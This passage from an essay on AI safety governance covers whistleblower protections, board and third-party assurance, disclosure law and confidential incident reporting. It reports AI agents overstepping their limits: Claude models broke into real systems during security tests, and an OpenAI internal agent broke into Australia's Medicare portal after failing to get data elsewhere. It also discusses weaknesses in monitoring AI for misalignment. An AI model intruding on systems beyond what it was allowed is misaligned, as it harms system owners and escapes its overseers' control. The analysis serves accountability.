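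SB 53 sets the highest bar for danger. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The California Labor Code's *§ 1107* (2025) also requires particular kinds of event, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The chief risk officer feared that people would use the model to hack into critical systems, and that warning might not qualify because people would be directing the attacks. An employee who had noticed the weak test environment before the attack on Hugging Face might also have struggled to show that it could lead to $1 billion in damage.

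Legislators also narrowed the list of protected people by removing contractors, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes further gaps to late amendments. An engineer outside the safety team who finds a dangerous fault has to rely on the general law, which requires identifying a violation. This is odd for a safety measure, since high-reliability organizations let anyone raise an alarm.

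Grassley's bill would close much of this gap by protecting reports of dangers that break no law. Federal law has used a similarly worded standard for government employees for decades. A separate House bill would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, which covers most businesses (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, October 2026). It would cover many more workers than Grassley's, but a danger that breaks no rule may not count as wrongdoing.

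### Secrets and mistaken alarms

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. According to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology. Someone who published the details of a dangerous capability could do more harm than the company had done.

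But this is mainly an argument about who should receive a report. California Labor Code *§ 1107.1* (2025) protects disclosures to officials and to people inside the company, but gives no similar protection for handing documents to a newspaper. The chief risk officer could have told the Attorney General that the safeguards were failing without explaining how to get past them. The EU rules protect some public disclosures, for instance when the danger is imminent or when the authorities have not acted on a report in time. Public disclosure seems a reasonable last resort in such cases, although someone in a hurry may misjudge how imminent a danger is.

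Some whistleblowers will be wrong. The laws allow for this by requiring that the employee had reasonable grounds for the belief, not that the danger was real. Requiring proof would defeat the purpose, because the deciding evidence is often in files the employee cannot open. A false alarm sent to a regulator takes up some investigators' time and may delay a release, but one sent to 115 million readers is much harder to correct. Regulators can also suffer from alarm fatigue, so it is useful to require that a danger be specific, even when the threshold for its size is too high.

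### Retaliation that the law does not prevent

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research during their outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

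Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR and had given him no written reasons. OpenAI denies retaliating. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said these violations went beyond the researchers' dealings with METR.

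Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the researchers' remaining colleagues may not be able to either. Even if the firings were justified, people who do not know the reasons may become more reluctant to talk to evaluators. SB 53 might not help someone who lost a job over such conversations, because it does not list private evaluators among the recipients of disclosures.

Former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued in June 2026, making the unproven claim that the company fired him after he repeatedly warned its leaders about risks from its chatbot Grok (Daily Journal, *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings*, 2026).

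SB 53 makes such cases somewhat easier to win, though winning does not guarantee the employee a job at another AI company. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Employees who win can recover attorney's fees. The California Labor Code also keeps a court's order in force while the developer appeals, so a company cannot wear down an employee simply by prolonging the case.

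Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that insiders help expose wrongdoing and often suffer for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their duties significantly changed. The sample probably overstates how badly employees usually fare after speaking up, because it includes only exposed frauds and leaves out employees whose warnings led their companies to fix a problem quietly.

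The same study found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The economists attribute much of the difference to a federal law that gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. The law often applies in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. SB 53 offers compensation for retaliation but no reward for reporting, so an AI safety researcher with unvested equity still has a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

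## Disclosure to boards, auditors, regulators and the public

A board or regulator that learns of danger only from whistleblowers depends on employees who may lose their jobs and equity by speaking up. In Hendrycks's account, assurance is meant to supply the same information routinely. Internal assurance informs executives and the board, and external assurance informs everyone else.

### What reaches the board

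Hendrycks recommends clear reporting lines within the company and an internal audit team that is independent of senior management. The team reports directly to the board and checks whether the company's risk management works. Without that independence, managers would in effect be evaluating their own risk management.

Auditors can also find things that managers do not know. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog analysis, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) relevant to chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so even candid executives could not have told the board about it. An auditor who tests whether a filter is running, instead of asking the people in charge of it, might catch such a gap.

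"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, also recommends that AI developers appoint a chief risk officer, a senior executive responsible for assessing and reducing risk. The idea comes from industries such as finance, where US rules require the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The post does little good if it is left vacant, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank for about eight months in 2022, the year before the bank collapsed.

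Anthropic has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose members of its board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August risk report but had not done so. METR reviewed parts of the report under an arrangement with the company, but a reviewer who answers to the trust would have less reason to worry about pleasing management.

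### Why disclosure changes behavior

Hendrycks's examples of external assurance include published safety plans and system cards, which describe a model and the tests it went through. He also lists third-party audits, red teaming, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults.

The 2023 overview recommends outside red teams but warns that they cannot find every problem the company itself might find. It therefore proposes that developers should have to make a positive case that their plans are safe before training begins, including predictions of the new system's likely hazards and plans for monitoring it. This shifts the burden of proof away from regulators, who would need information that only the developer holds to show that a model is dangerous. A developer that has to show safety delays its own training if it withholds that information.

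The textbook cites the systems theorist Donella Meadows for the idea that information flows create accountability. Her best example is a 1986 US law that made factories report their emissions of hazardous chemicals. The law did not lower any emission limit, but Meadows reported that emissions had fallen 40 percent by 1990, and that one company cut its own by 90 percent to get off a list of the top ten polluters. The factories supplied the figures themselves and also faced other pressures, so disclosure probably does not explain the whole reported drop.

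Preparing to share information with outsiders can also help a company find problems it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material to share with METR, staff came across transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The company might have found the fourth incident eventually, but it found it at that point because staff were preparing material for an outside organization to examine.

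### What METR saw and the public did not

In its second *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples left out of the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process.

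Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

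A reader of the public version could therefore learn the correct rating but misunderstand the reason for it. The reason matters because models keep becoming more capable, so reassurance based on their limits will not last. A board that saw only the word "low" would not know that the rating depended on those limits.

METR's access then improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

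Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and used it heavily in November. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

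In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public got a better-informed verdict with less evidence to check it by. The verdict was still useful, because few outsiders could have reached it from the public report.

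Evaluators who work in a company's offices may come to adopt its views. The NRC has the same problem with the inspectors it stations at nuclear plants, and it moves them to another site after at most seven years. METR has at least shown that it will contradict its host. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support the conclusion it drew about automated research.

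### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on June 19, 2026, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

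OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after the email.

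These delays have different causes. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to record what its agent had done. That was a failure of monitoring, and no disclosure rule can make a company report something it has not noticed. The next four weeks are harder to excuse. The vulnerability in the government server was still there in September, so OpenAI knew about it all that time while the people who could fix it were unaware. The Australian government was mostly responsible for the last nine days, though a phone call to its cybersecurity agency would probably have shortened them.

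The email was fairly informative. OpenAI explained how the model had got in and what it had read, said there was no evidence that the model had seen patient records, and offered a briefing. But nobody saw the email when it mattered, as with the covered warning light at Three Mile Island.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The agent may have affected three other government systems, according to Hollingworth.

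OpenAI has since published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), which gives the total as of October 16. Other developers and researchers can learn from these reports, and a company that wanted to hide its failures would not have compiled them. But an early private warning would help the owner of a vulnerable server much more than a public report months later.

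### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover disclosure by the largest developers, although one of them is not yet in force.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What developers disclose | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and regular summaries to the state of catastrophic risk from internal use | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
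| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed in December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 | A public safety framework | 72 hours |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI (EU) | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the AI Act, which the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce against these developers since August 2026 | A safety framework and model reports to the AI Office, with public summaries where needed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

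SB 53 probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. An agent that reads files on a foreign government's server and hurts nobody does not clearly meet that definition. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems a closer match, but it is unclear whether it covers an internal agent that attacks a system outside Europe.

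Even a report under these rules would have gone to officials in California or Brussels. They could have passed the warning on, but none of the three sets of rules focuses on notifying the victim. A duty to notify the owner of any system that an agent has entered without permission would have helped Services Australia more. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

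SB 53 also lets companies redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they redacted, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years. The state may therefore be able to check later whether a company withheld something for safety or to avoid embarrassment. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would probably worry a company of this size less than the publicity.

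### How much companies publish

The best-known measure of public disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Companies could submit their own reports. For six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information with some help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand. Companies could then respond to their scores.

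The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. The researchers had substantially changed the indicators, so the fall does not by itself prove that companies became more secretive. But they also found cases where a company had stopped disclosing something it used to disclose.

Many of the indicators have little to do with preventing accidents. A company earns points for disclosing its energy use or how it pays for licensed data. The public may have good reason to know these things, but disclosing them would not have helped Services Australia. The findings on testing are closer to Hendrycks's concern. Companies usually published results of risk evaluations, but often with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them, and only some let outsiders test a model before release.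 The score also does not measure what the board knows.

### Hendrycks and xAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, one of the two lowest scorers, named Hendrycks as an adviser when it launched in July 2023. TechCrunch still described him as xAI's safety adviser in July 2025, when researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the company for releasing the model Grok 4 without a system card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI* (2025), Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not published the results.

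That reply falls short of his own standard, since external assurance is meant to let outsiders examine the evidence. xAI published a model card about six weeks after the release, along with a new version of its safety framework. The framework includes some of what he recommends, such as protected channels for staff and a plan to put named people in charge of particular risks. This plan is looser than having a chief risk officer and an independent audit team.

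The framework also sets numerical limits, which are easier to check than a general promise. Under one of them, xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI that measures whether a model under pressure will contradict its beliefs. Grok 4 passed with a dishonesty rate of 43 percent. Publishing that figure is good transparency, but it also shows how undemanding the limit is. Meeting it falls far short of the positive case for safety that Hendrycks wants before training.

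xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code but not the chapter on transparency. It was not among the four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside developers. An adviser does not run the company, so xAI's record is weak evidence of what Hendrycks believes. It is better evidence that having an adviser who recommends transparency does not make a company transparent.

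### Disclosure as safetywashing

The 2023 overview warns that a company can publish a great deal in order to look safe, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call safetywashing. In a 2024 paper on the subject, Hendrycks and colleagues found that many tests presented as measures of safety closely track a model's general ability. A developer could therefore report steady progress on safety just by building more capable models.

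Kroll and colleagues extend the criticism to model audits and documentation, which they regard as rituals unless somebody shows that they reduce risk. They describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The tanker record was true but misleading, because the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. Boeing did not communicate those differences to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

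Anthropic faced a similar complaint after its models' break-ins. In a letter to Congress, it attributed them to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the letter in a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, along with a revised safety policy that dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded some mistakes but said the company had done more for safety, at real commercial cost, than the list suggested. He cited its support for SB 53 and its strong safeguards against biological misuse.

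How much a company sacrifices for a safety measure is a reasonable test of its sincerity but a poor test of safety, because the measure may not work. The better reply to the charge of safetywashing is that critics can check specific claims. METR could find the argument in the risk report inadequate only because the report included it. SB 53 adds a legal risk by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These checks work only if someone outside the company can see the underlying evidence, so the objection is a reason to prefer audits to promotional material.

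### Dangerous information

Disclosure can also spread dangerous information, so the 2023 overview recommends publication reviews, in which an internal board decides whether research is too dangerous to release. It also recommends information security strong enough to resist state-backed hackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that governments and developers must keep model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

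Yet the strategy in the same paper depends on transparency between states. The paper predicts that rival powers will deter each other from seizing control through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. A state that misjudges a rival's project might attack a harmless data center, so the paper calls for more visibility into these projects, possibly through AI inspectors that could confirm compliance without revealing other secrets. METR's role at Anthropic is somewhat similar, since it sees the confidential evidence and publishes its conclusion.

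The difficulty is who decides what stays secret. Hendrycks should take Anthropic's reason for its redactions in November seriously, because he counts an AI race among the main sources of catastrophic risk, and details that speed up rivals could intensify it. But any company would also want to keep such details from its competitors. Readers cannot tell the two motives apart, and METR, which has seen the material, could describe some of it only vaguely. A regulator with access to the full text could settle such disputes without publishing anything. The principle of least privilege allows this access, because judging redactions would be part of the regulator's task.

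### Confidential reporting in aviation

Disclosure can also make people inside an organization less honest. An engineer who expects all their admissions to end up in a regulator's file or a newspaper may stop making them, and the company's lawyers may encourage this.

Aviation faced the problem in the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, outside Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the program with FAA funding.

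Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read them, call the reporter if something is unclear, and remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database. They report urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will waive the penalty for someone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have had no other in the past five years.

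The system has received more than two million reports since 1976 and now receives around 100,000 a year. These numbers show that people will describe their own mistakes if the recipient cannot punish them. Because reporting is voluntary, they cannot show whether flying is getting safer. Confidential reporting of near misses has not replaced mandatory disclosure, since airlines must still report accidents to the authorities.

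A similar scheme for AI could collect reports from engineers at every developer and give the other developers the kind of warning that TWA never received. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, whereas thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft. A description of an unusual training failure might identify the company and even the team. The body running the scheme would often have to publish the general lesson without the details of the incident, or wait until several companies had reported the same fault.
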